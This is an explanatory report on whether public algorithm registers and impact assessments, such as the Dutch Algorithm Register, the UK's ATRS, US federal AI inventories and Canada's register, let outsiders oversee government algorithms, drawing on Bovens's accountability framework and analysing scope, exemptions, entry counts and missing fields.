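# Do public registers and impact assessments of government algorithms enable oversight?

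## What registers and impact assessments are, and what oversight requires

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that a government uses, with a structured entry for each. An impact assessment is a structured account of how a system could affect people and how the agency plans to reduce the risks. The agency that wants the system normally writes it before deployment. Canada made impact assessments compulsory for federal agencies in 2019, and the first city registers appeared soon afterwards. Supporters of both hope that someone outside the agency, such as an auditor, a court, a journalist or a person whose benefit has stopped, will be able to find a system, judge it and get it changed.

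In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) apply the word "algorithm" broadly, to technologies that use machine learning or explicitly programmed rules to inform or carry out government actions. This covers both a model that predicts which homeless people will cost a county the most and a fixed formula for eligibility. It is hard to say how simple a tool can be and still count. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent their first months unable to agree on what such a system was, including whether an Excel spreadsheet could be one. They argued in the abstract, partly because the city was reluctant to give them data on the systems it already ran, which a register would at least have listed.

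### A register entry, field by field

The Netherlands has a national register, the Dutch Algorithm Register. One entry, about cameras at the edge of a pedestrian zone, has six parts in the search results.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | The municipality uses cameras to check whether vehicles may enter a pedestrian zone. The camera reads the number plate and an algorithm checks for permission. If there is none, a picture goes on for enforcement. |
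| Last change | 31 July 2025, 11:14 |
| Publication standard | Version 1.0 |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | Left empty by the municipality |
| Status | In use |

The description is plain enough that a driver who receives a letter from the municipality could work out roughly what happened. "Last change" is when someone last edited the entry, which may not be when the system last changed. The publication standard is the version of the template. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *About algorithms* explains that "impactful" covers algorithms that have legal consequences for people, or that the government uses to classify people.

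When the impact assessment field is empty, a reader cannot tell whether the municipality made no assessment, made one and did not record it, or thought none necessary. Another entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, for software that picks text out of notarial deeds to help levy taxes, does list a "DPIA". This is a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires before risky processing of personal data. But from that abbreviation in the summary, a reader can learn only that the document exists.

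Each summary has a longer form behind it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes the form's four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning, and metadata. In the functioning section, for example, the agency must state whether the system is self-learning.

### Where the instruments came from

The model for impact assessments was environmental law. American federal agencies must write a statement of what a proposed action would do to the environment before they go ahead with it. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed something similar for software. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, asked public agencies for five things:

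1. a self-assessment of existing and proposed systems, covering fairness, bias and other harms;
2. a process through which outside researchers could review the systems over time;
3. public notice of the systems and the assessments before the agency acquires anything;
4. a period for public comment;
5. a way for affected people to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

They wanted assessments done before an agency signed a contract, when objections are easiest to address. They also wanted assessments to cover every system, however an agency acquired it. In New Orleans, for example, the data-analysis company Palantir had given the police its platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council than an ordinary purchase would have been. After the arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it.

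Reisman and colleagues credited the environmental precedent with informing the public and making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but granted that it had by no means solved environmental degradation. They were more critical of data protection impact assessments, the kind in the notarial-deeds entry, because agencies do not share them with the public and outside researchers have no built-in right to review them.

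Canada made the idea an obligation a year later. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire before they deploy an automated decision system, and the score determines how strict the safeguards must be. Agencies also publish the results, according to the OECD's survey *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* accurately describes the Canadian form as a checklist-style algorithmic impact assessment. The questionnaire, which an agency fills in about its own project, corresponds to the first item on AI Now's list, and publishing the answers corresponds to part of the third.

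Registers began in cities. By the account of Peljto and colleagues, Amsterdam and Helsinki published theirs in September 2020; the Dutch government's own account, in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), dates both to 2019. National schemes followed quickly:

- On 3 December 2020 a presidential executive order told each United States federal agency to prepare an inventory of its AI use cases, current and planned, leaving out classified and sensitive ones. In these AI use case inventories each entry is one use of AI by one agency.
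- The United Kingdom launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template with a public repository of completed records, in 2021. According to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, it is now mandatory for all departments and for the arm's-length bodies that serve or deal directly with the public.
- The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022.

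The Dutch register was prompted by the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters between 2004 and 2019. Dual nationality was one of the indicators of possible fraud. The country's data protection authority found that the processing of dual nationals' data was unlawful and discriminatory (DutchNews, *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog*, 2023).

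The House of Representatives called for a national register, and the government still presents the scandal as the example of what such a register should help prevent. In written questions to the state secretary during the 2022–2023 session, the House asked whether the register should show the grounds for decisions, for instance that nationality plays a role. The state secretary answered a related question by pointing to the field for technical functioning and the option of linking to source code, and said that the ministry encouraged agencies to fill in as many fields as possible. If agencies are only encouraged to fill in fields, one that prefers not to mention nationality can leave the field empty.

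### How common they are now

Counts of registers depend on what they include. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), written for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, listed 83 repositories of public algorithms in November 2024, of which 75 were active. The May 2024 draft had found 69 active ones, and that older figure still circulates. Both figures overstate how widely the practice has spread. Thirty-seven of the 75 were American, largely because each federal agency posts its own inventory, and 14 were Dutch. Universities, campaign groups or private organisations, not governments, produced 13 of the 83.

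A search by country better shows how widespread registers are. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, searched for national-level sources in June and July 2026 and found them in 17 countries. Their full collection has 8,368 records covering 72 countries, but most of that breadth comes from international collections that outsiders compiled, and the same system can appear in several of them.

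The OECD's survey is stricter about what qualifies. It covers 36 member countries in 2023 and 2024; the United States and Germany did not take part. Thirty-five of the 36 used AI somewhere in government. Six had an open algorithm register: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Fourteen required a risk assessment before deployment.

In the same survey, three of 36 governments (Australia, Canada and Estonia) required agencies to report their AI use cases to a central repository, and ten more had a repository that agencies could contribute to voluntarily. Such a repository can be internal to government; Australia, for example, has one but is not among the six countries with an open register.

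Individual registers have grown fast. The Dutch Algorithm Register held 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026. But without an estimate of how many algorithms Dutch public bodies run, nobody can calculate the register's coverage, meaning the percentage of systems that should be registered that are.

### What accountability requires

Publishing a list is an act of transparency, and people often use that word interchangeably with accountability. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, argues that they should not. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union and not about software, but his definition has the advantage that one can check whether a given arrangement meets it. Accountability for him is a relationship between an actor, here the agency, and a forum, meaning some particular person or body to which the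 agency must answer. It has three stages:

1. **Information.** The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. **Debate.** The forum can question the actor, and can dispute both the information and the conduct.
3. **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly treatment, gives these same steps as the usual way of breaking the concept down.

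Scholars have disagreed about whether the third stage is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of a sanction is essential, because without it the actor is only providing information and can stop when it likes. The forum does not have to impose the sanction. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanction" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. The forum also does not need to hold the power to impose consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose a failing that it cannot correct, and parliament can then press the minister, who can press the agency.

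On this definition, a register cannot be a form of accountability by itself, because it addresses the public at large and Bovens requires a specific forum. It can, however, provide information to the forums he lists for public bodies generally: parliaments and the media, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and interest groups. A register may also ease what he calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty outsiders have in finding out who contributed what to a decision. For example, when a vendor built a system, one department bought it and another runs it, an entry that names the responsible organisation gives a complainant somewhere to start.

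Impact assessments fit the definition less neatly, because they predict what a system will do, whereas accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place. Bovens would class AI Now's public comment period as consultation, which may make a decision more legitimate but involves no judgement or consequences. Only the fifth item on AI Now's list, the right to challenge, clearly belongs to accountability. An assessment is still useful afterwards as a record of what the agency expected. An auditor who finds that a system wrongly flags one group more than another can ask whether the agency foresaw this and what it promised to do.

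### Six links from filing to correction

For a government algorithm, Bovens's three stages break down into six conditions. The first four belong to the information stage, the fifth to debate and the sixth to consequences.

1. The agency lists the system.
2. The entry describes the system in enough depth for a reader to judge it.
3. The agency keeps the entry current.
4. Someone has assessed what the system could do to people, and the result is available.
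5. Someone outside the team that runs the system, and able to judge it, reads all this and can ask questions.
6. Someone can force a change to the system, to its use or to its past decisions.

The pedestrian-zone cameras show how failing one of the six conditions can prevent oversight even when the other five are met. If the municipality replaces the software without updating the register entry, even a competent auditor would study a system that no longer exists. If the entry is current but there is no impact assessment, the auditor knows how the cameras work but has no statement about errors or harms to test. And if both documents are in order and the auditor finds a fault, the municipality can keep using the cameras unless a court, a regulator or the council can make it stop.

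The fifth condition is the easiest to take for granted when designing a register. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) quotes the scholar Albert Meijer's point that transparency contributes to accountability "when there are actors capable of processing the information". Few drivers at a pedestrian zone, for example, could assess an error rate. Critics, including Rotterdam's court of auditors, have therefore proposed that registers be aimed at oversight authorities and watchdog groups rather than citizens in general. They seem right to object to a single format for everyone, but it is unclear whether the watchdogs have time to use the registers.

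Even if most systems meet each condition, far fewer may meet all six. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds for 80 percent of a government's systems and that failures are independent. All six then hold for 0.8^6 of the systems, or about 26 percent. In practice, failures are surely not independent, because an agency that fills in its entries carefully probably assesses its systems carefully too. In the extreme case, the same 20 percent of systems fail every condition and the other 80 percent meet all six. But a high overall percentage can still overstate oversight if the systems missing from the register are the ones most likely to hurt people.

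Some links are also easier to replace than others. Outsiders can discover an unlisted system through a leak, a reporter's work or a freedom-of-information request, which is a legal demand for a document a public body holds. Palantir's platform in New Orleans came to light even though the city had no register. If an agency has made no assessment, a watchdog can make its own, though this takes resources. Nothing can replace the sixth link, but it can be informal. In New Orleans, the mayor's office acted without a court order.

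The test so far has been what registers and impact assessments do for outsiders, but some supporters have a different aim, to discipline agencies from within. One of AI Now's four policy goals was to build up agencies' own expertise in evaluating the systems they build or buy. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *About the Algorithm Register* lists seven goals, which include control by society and the effect of filling in the form, which forces officials to explain how they decide and how they use algorithms. On this view, an entry may have served its purpose even if nobody reads it, and research on Dutch civil servants reports some effect of this kind.

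Bovens describes a parallel in education, where the Dutch and British school inspectorates put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Those head teachers, however, were already subject to inspection and had potential readers. Officials have less reason to take care over a form if no inspector checks it and they learn over some years that nobody reads it. The internal aim can therefore succeed for a time without outside readers or inspectors, but they probably strengthen it.

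## Which systems get registered

An agency can register a system only if someone there knows it exists and an official decides that it belongs in the register. Which systems belong depends on the country. For example, a British department need not publish a record of a chatbot that civil servants use to draft letters if the tool neither influences decisions about the public nor interacts with the public. An American agency can mention such a chatbot once, in a separate list of common uses. The Netherlands Court of Audit left such ad hoc use out of its 2024 survey of government AI (NL Times, 2024). As a result, what is probably the most widespread form of AI in government offices hardly appears in any official count.

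### Definitions and scope

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the rules for agencies' annual AI inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence act and counts uses, not products. A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission or deliver a service, so one product can have many entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 entries for uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. Agencies must list a use from the development stage onwards and keep a discontinued use in the inventory for a further year, marked as retired. OMB tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure whether it counts.

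The British rule is narrower. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for a tool in pilot or full use if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. Scoring or sorting cases within a longer process counts as significant influence. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on its context than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if it digitises an archive, but it needs one if it reads paper application forms, because it may misread some people's handwriting and so affect their chances. A model that forecasts demand for a public service is normally outside the mandate because it does not affect decisions about particular people.

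The test keeps out many trivial tools, but the official who applies it has to predict what a tool's errors will affect. The mandate also covers only central government, though some councils publish records voluntarily.

The Dutch definition of an algorithm is a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question, which is broad enough to cover almost any software. According to *Netherlands* (2026), Dutch law has no definition of an automated administrative decision that would narrow this down, and policy documents vary. In practice, the register's categories determine what ministries publish. Category A is high-risk AI as defined by the EU's AI Act, and category B is "impactful" algorithms, those with direct legal consequences for people. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, an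 annual report on central government operations, ministries agreed to register all of category A by the end of 2025 and to make plans for category B.

### Exemptions

The largest exemptions concern security. OMB excuses the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory altogether, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. These exemptions also limit auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, selected 12 agencies for a review of generative AI but compared the inventories of only 11, because Defense is exempt from some of the reporting. Law enforcement has no blanket exemption. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) counts 170 Justice Department entries in 2025 that support law enforcement.

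The United Kingdom, by contrast, put its Ministry of Defence in the first group of departments subject to the mandate, and officials decide field by field what to withhold. They are to imagine that someone has made a freedom-of-information request for the finished record. They publish what they would have to release, and they generalise the rest or mark it as exempt, preferably with a reason. They publish nothing only if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. This seems the better method for oversight, since outsiders can still see from a record full of exempt fields that a tool exists and ask about it. However, they cannot count the tools that have no published record.

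American civilian agencies produce two versions of the inventory. They submit one to OMB and publish the other, from which they can remove any use that the law allows them to withhold. OMB does not accept some reasons for withholding a use, such as avoiding embarrassment or the tool not being public-facing. But the 2025 guidance requires agencies to publish a count of withheld uses only where they have also waived a risk management practice for those uses. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to submit metrics on the uses they did not inventory individually, but the 2025 guidance does not. Without such figures, readers of the public version cannot tell how many uses it omits.

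Dutch bodies may withhold an algorithm from the register if publication would help people to game it. This usually concerns algorithms that select people for fraud checks, the kind of system that led parliament to ask for a register. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Plannings- en voortgangsbrief OCW over vulling van het rijksbrede Algoritmeregister* (2025), an internal memo with a draft letter to parliament, gives an example. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm in its checks on students who said they lived away from their parents. In 2023 it emerged that the algorithm indirectly discriminated. DUO treats it as exempt but intends to publish what it safely can after registering its category B algorithms. The memo concludes that publication is not currently an issue because the algorithm is out of use while DUO redesigns it.

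A good argument for the exemption is that someone who knows which answers trigger a check can avoid giving them. That justifies leaving out some or all of the risk factors, but not hiding that the system exists. The British rules call for roughly this approach, with the record still published but less detail in the sensitive fields.

### Common uses in a separate list

OMB allows agencies to report twenty common uses of AI collectively, including transcribing meetings, unlocking phones by face recognition, writing code, drafting documents and sorting incoming email. OMB's reason is that agencies cannot practicably report every instance of AI in commercial software individually. These collective reports go in a separate file. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for instance, offers one download for individual uses and another for consolidated ones. The government-wide consolidated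 file records whether each agency uses commercial AI for certain common tasks, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). The total of 3,611 does not include this file.

Collective reporting hides how widely agencies use these products. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to OMB's deputy director for management, more than three quarters of the large federal agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. A deployment of that size can appear as a single line in the consolidated file, while a pilot with a handful of users gets its own entry. Agencies also seem to differ on which uses they report collectively, since 102 Copilot uses appear in the main inventory.

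Thousands of entries about meeting transcripts would not help anyone, and OMB still requires an individual entry for any use that an agency classes as high-impact, and therefore subject to minimum risk management practices. That safeguard works only if the agency notices when a routine tool has become consequential. Sorting email, for example, is harmless in a press office but may determine who waits longest for an answer in an office that handles benefit claims. The British policy, by contrast, requires a record for a tool that summarises submissions from the public so that officials can act on the summary.

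Agencies group related algorithms into single entries in the main registers too. The Dutch tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms in mid-2025. The Ministry of Finance told parliament that the authority had dealt with 39 of them and, after grouping related ones, had published 35 entries. A register can therefore have fewer entries than an agency has algorithms, even if the agency has left nothing out.

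### The agency's own search

In each of these schemes, the agency looks for its own systems. British organisations map the tools covered by the scope policy and then write the records, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). This is difficult for an organisation with decades of software. DUO was doing it as part of a three-year programme, and according to the Education Ministry's memo, nobody had provided money for the work and skilled staff were scarce. Municipalities may be worse placed. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, found that decentralised authorities use most of the public sector's AI and cites surveys in which municipal organisations had limited oversight of their own systems.

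American agencies had a poor record at first. Das and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Stanford researchers that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published their required inventories. GAO then reviewed 20 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. OMB's 2024 rules required agencies to write compliance plans, but nearly half of the plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive.

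Some of this has improved. An agency that uses no AI must now post a notice saying so, so outsiders can tell an agency with nothing to report from one that has not reported. But Brookings, which interviewed current and former federal technologists, still found offices unsure of what to report and in how much detail. It also warns that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body the Trump administration launched in early 2025. This gap is important because DOGE worked across many agencies at once and its stated targets included waste and fraud in federal programmes.

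### The counts

| Scheme | Latest count | What an entry describes | Who has listed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,611 (2025 inventory) | One use of AI by one agency | 41 agencies, by Brookings' count |
| United Kingdom | 125 (early 2026) | One tool | Departments, arm's-length bodies, some councils |
| Netherlands | Over 1,300 (April 2026) | One algorithm, or a cluster of them | More than 500 public bodies |
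| Canada | 409 (April 2026 study) | One system | 42 departments and agencies |

These figures do not support a ranking of the four countries. The Dutch register includes municipalities and simple rule-based software. The American inventory includes tools that are not yet in use or no longer in use. About 9 percent of its entries are retired, and nearly 60 percent of the entries that give a stage are in development or in pilot. Das and Guha conclude that such instruments do not directly reflect what governments do with AI, because institutional scope, the design of the form and reporting practice all affect what they show.

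Most of the British records are recent. The government announced the mandate in February 2024, more than two years after it published the standard. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service reported 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, so the voluntary years and the first months of the mandate had produced about six. The total then doubled in less than a year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 government departments had met a pledge to publish records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. The pledge covered only tools that the departments themselves had identified, and it did not extend to their associated public bodies.

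The Dutch government is aiming for 1,600 descriptions in 2026, Digital Government reports. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) counts 409 systems in Canada's register, from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Many of the others are small and may use no AI, but outsiders can't tell from the register alone which use none and which have not listed what they use.

In the United States, the number of agencies that reported AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, and nine of the 41 were reporting for the first time. Government Executive counts 56 submitting agencies, and neither source explains the difference. Large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) account for 76 percent of the entries. They average 211 entries each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. Brookings attributes this gap partly to different missions and partly to resources for experimenting with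 AI. Differences in resources for filling in inventories could also contribute, and the counts can't separate the effects of these two kinds of resources.

### Checking a register against an outside count

Calculating the share of systems in a register requires a total from outside it, and the best available estimate comes from the Netherlands. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used. They reported 433 systems, of which 5 percent were in the Algorithm Register.

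The 5 percent figure overstates the failure. The 433 systems included 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already abandoned, and DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) points out that not every AI system had to be in the register. About two thirds of the systems served mainly internal processes. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that 120 systems were in regular use. Five percent of 433 is about 22 systems, so the register covered at most about 18 percent of the systems in regular use (22/120).

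Even 18 percent is low for a register that had been open for almost two years. The figure is out of date, because ministries have registered many more algorithms since then, but it is still the only one of its kind among these four countries. The survey left out military and intelligence systems and ad hoc chatbots, and it relied on what the organisations told the auditors. The Court found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Where the duty to register depends on the classification, that incentive also affects which systems get registered.

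Outsiders have also compiled lists without asking agencies to classify anything. A census of 142 American federal agencies in 2020, before any official inventory existed, found 157 uses of AI in 64 of them. In Britain the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register called Tracking Automated Government, which draws on freedom-of-information requests. Researchers in Canada maintain a list under the same name, and in France a civil-society group, the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, keeps a similar one. These lists can include tools that agencies have never published, but they depend on what somebody thought to ask about, so their totals are minimums.

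Campaign groups' lists of government algorithms could help test how complete the official registers are. Suppose a group learns of 50 tools from court papers, leaks and contract notices, without consulting the register, and then finds 20 of them in it. The register's coverage is then about 40 percent. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals in a second catch. The method assumes that the group was equally likely to learn of registered and unregistered tools. But an agency that keeps a tool out of the register probably doesn't talk about it elsewhere, so the true coverage is probably lower than 40 percent. Campaign groups also mostly look for tools that might hurt people, so an estimate from their lists would be a poor guide to government AI in general but a better one to the systems for which registration matters most.

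### Why the American total grew by 105 percent and by 69 percent

Government Executive reported that the 2025 inventory was 105 percent larger than the previous one, while FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70 percent and Brookings at 69 percent. The percentages differ because the sources use different totals for 2024, although they agree on the total for 2025.

On 17 December 2024 OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. That was an early version. The final one had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, a figure that PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* repeats and that matches the file Das and colleagues analysed. The two growth rates follow directly:

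- 3,611 / 1,757 ≈ 2.055, an increase of about 105 percent;
- 3,611 / 2,133 ≈ 1.693, an increase of about 69 percent.

The lower figure is correct because it compares complete inventories. The higher figure counts uses that agencies added to the 2024 inventory after December as if they were growth in 2025.

Even the 69 percent increase partly reflects changes in reporting rather than growth in federal use of AI. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, accounting for 407 of the 1,478 additional entries, more than a quarter. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had included research and development uses that it had not previously reported, in response to changed requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. Without NASA, the total rose about 51 percent, from 2,115 to 3,186.

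The research exemption can produce swings of this size. OMB exempts basic and applied research, but not research meant to develop a particular application for the agency's own use. It also requires an entry if the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved a plan to move it into operation. At a research agency, many projects could be classified either way. The Energy Department's inventory has also fluctuated. It grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research and development. It then shrank in 2024 and rose by 330 percent to 340 uses in 2025.

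Some of the remaining growth is surely real. Most agencies reported more uses than the year before, and when Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings was asked whether the cause was better reporting or new uses, she answered that it was "probably both and also NASA". Nobody can divide the 51 percent between the two, because that would require knowing which of the 2025 entries describe AI that already existed in 2024. Das and colleagues linked 1,332 entries across the two years, but they caution that the unlinked ones are not necessarily new, since agencies rename, merge and split uses.

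### A backlog that shrank without registrations

A count can also mislead in the other direction. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior publishes how many algorithms each ministry registered in a year and how many it still has to register. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the backlog of impactful algorithms fell by 222, from 312 to 90, but ministries registered only 160. At least 62 algorithms therefore left the backlog without being registered.

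The Education Ministry accounts for most of this. Its backlog fell from 100 to 10 in a year when it registered no algorithms. In a July 2025 memo, the ministry had predicted something like this. Many of DUO's algorithms are direct technical translations of legislation, and the ministry reasoned that these have no significant effect on the outcome beyond what the law already prescribes, so they did not count as impactful and did not need to be registered.

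The argument for excluding programs that directly translate a law has some force. If a program only multiplies an amount fixed by statute, a student can find the amount in the statute. But officials and programmers can misread a law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the failures listed in *Designing transparency for government AI*, generated false debts with quite simple arithmetic. If these programs are excluded, the public has to trust that the translation is correct, which an outsider might want to check.

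Something similar happened with high-risk AI. Ministries had 15 such systems still to register at the end of 2024, registered eight in 2025, and ended the year with none outstanding, so at least seven left the backlog without a registration. Six had been on the Education Ministry's list. By July 2025 the ministry was reporting that its own services used no high-risk AI, although some independent bodies linked to it did. Those bodies are responsible for their own registrations. The Interior Ministry's table does not cover them or the police, who had more AI systems than any other organisation in the Court of Audit's survey.

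The Interior Ministry's statement that all ministries have finished registering their high-risk AI is therefore accurate for the systems that ministries now place in that category. The ministry has asked central government's internal audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the register, including whether organisations assign algorithms to the right risk category. A published count gives an outsider good evidence that at least that many entries exist and a fair indication of which agencies have not reported at all. It is evidence of growth only if the rules and the baseline stay the same, and of coverage only alongside a count of what agencies left out. The Dutch table comes closest to providing that second count. Because it has a column for algorithms still to be registered, anyone who compares two years can see that the Education Ministry's 90 disappeared and can ask where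 they went. A register that publishes only its entries would not have shown their removal.

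## What register entries say

To judge a system from its register entry, a reader needs to know what the system does, whom it affects, how often it errs, what staff do with its output, who supplied it and how to object. Most registers explain reasonably well what systems do, but many forms have no field for errors or objections.

### Fields that forms leave out

Das and Guha found national sources in 17 countries. They compared the columns in 14 national registers and two international collections that had usable data. They grouped columns on the same subject into 23 common fields, even when the wording differed. All 16 sources give a system's name and the responsible organisation, 15 give the type of technology, and 14 include a description. The table matches some of these fields to questions a reader might ask.

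| Question | Relevant fields | Which sources have them |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Description, technology, stage of development | Almost all |
| Whom does it affect? | Intended users, risks | Only the Dutch and American data cover risks |
| How often does it err? | External evaluation | Only the French and American data |
| What do staff do with the output? | Human involvement | Wording varies, from "human intervention" to whether a human takes part in the final decision |
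| Who supplied it? | Developer, procurement | Varies; Canada has fields for developer and vendor |
| How can someone object? | Appeal mechanism | Only the American data |

The count for appeals is probably too low, because Das and Guha worked from the data that governments release, which can have fewer fields than the form officials complete. The United Kingdom's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*, for example, has two tiers, and the more detailed one includes a field for appeals and review. Even so, a person who wants to contest a decision will find no such field in most national registers. Only France and the Netherlands have a field for the legal basis, which that person would also want to know.

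These fields are not hard to draft, because a form with most of them already exists. Eurocities, a network of European cities, developed a shared standard involving nine cities. As Peljto and colleagues describe it, officials must document how they monitor performance, how staff can intervene and how people can object. They must also describe the data used to train a system separately from the data it processes in use, whereas the Dutch national form has a single free-text field for both. The difference matters for a system trained on past fraud investigations, for example, because it may have learned whom investigators used to suspect. But participation in the standard is voluntary, and every field takes free text, so an official can fill a required field with a sentence that reveals little.

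Das and Guha distinguish between fields that a form lacks and fields that officials leave blank. If a form lacks a field, even a conscientious department will probably not supply the information, so whoever designs the form has to add the field. When officials leave a field blank, someone has to press the department to fill it in.

### Canada's 409 entries

Canada's register, which opened in November 2025, is a good example of missing fields. Four researchers analysed all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted the answers in fields such as users, developer and status, and coded the free text using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it (including training and law) and the discretion of the officials who use it. One researcher did the initial coding and all four settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often independent coders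 would have agreed, so their counts are more reliable than their interpretations of the text.

About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees to use. Around 21 percent use personal information. About 100 entries, or 24.4 percent, do not specify what data the system uses, and others mention only "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", Microsoft's file-sharing software. The entries are more informative about suppliers. Departments built 43 percent of the systems themselves and bought 38 percent from outside vendors, and Microsoft accounts for 46 systems.

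The Canadian form has a field for a system's primary users, who may not be the people the system affects. The 86 percent therefore doesn't show that most of these systems leave the public unaffected. The border agency's SSAName3, for instance, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its users are presumably border officers, but travellers have the most at stake. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review its matches, so a traveller cannot tell whether a match automatically leads to a search or is one of many things officers consider.

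The researchers found similar gaps elsewhere. Entries rarely mention how staff learn to interpret a system's output. Some describe a pilot in suitably tentative language, but others mention no errors even though the tasks they describe are bound to produce them. One system uses computer vision to verify the identity documents of people who apply for a social insurance number. Its entry includes the condition "when certain criteria are met" but does not address poor images or new kinds of forgery.

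*Bureaucratic Silences* argues that the register presents AI as reliable tools rather than as decision-making that people could contest. That seems fair, but the choice of fields may explain much of it. None of the fields the researchers list covers training, human review or error, so a department could complete every field without mentioning them. The government also promoted the register as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work. An official looking for a tool to reuse needs to know its capabilities and vendor, and has little use for a field about appeals.

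Departments can still volunteer more in the free text, and some have. In the entry for a security screening tool, for example, the department states that officers make the final decision.

### Blank fields, then and now

Early audits of the American and Dutch registers found many blanks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 uses, with the official instructions. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some lacked required items, such as a use's stage of development. This omission is serious because agencies reported that only about 200 of the 1,200 uses were in operation. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

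GAO recommended that each of the 15 agencies correct its inventory. By the summer of 2024, GAO had not closed any of these recommendations. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had sent newer inventories by then, but GAO still found gaps in both.

The Dutch evidence comes from a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023). Janssen found that 54.86 percent of all fields were empty, including the field for the system's provider in 98.29 percent of entries. His percentages fit a file of 117 entries, two of which would have named a provider. Some completed fields were wrong. One entry was marked "false" for use of the national register of citizens, but the explanation in the next column described how the algorithm used it.

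Janssen also reported that on average only about 15 percent of the dates, web addresses, email addresses and algorithm types were correct. He apparently counted blanks as incorrect, and the main problem was empty fields rather than wrong entries. For example, about 89 percent of entries had no web address and 8.55 percent had a correct one. If both figures describe the same field, agencies had entered 13 addresses and ten of them were correct.

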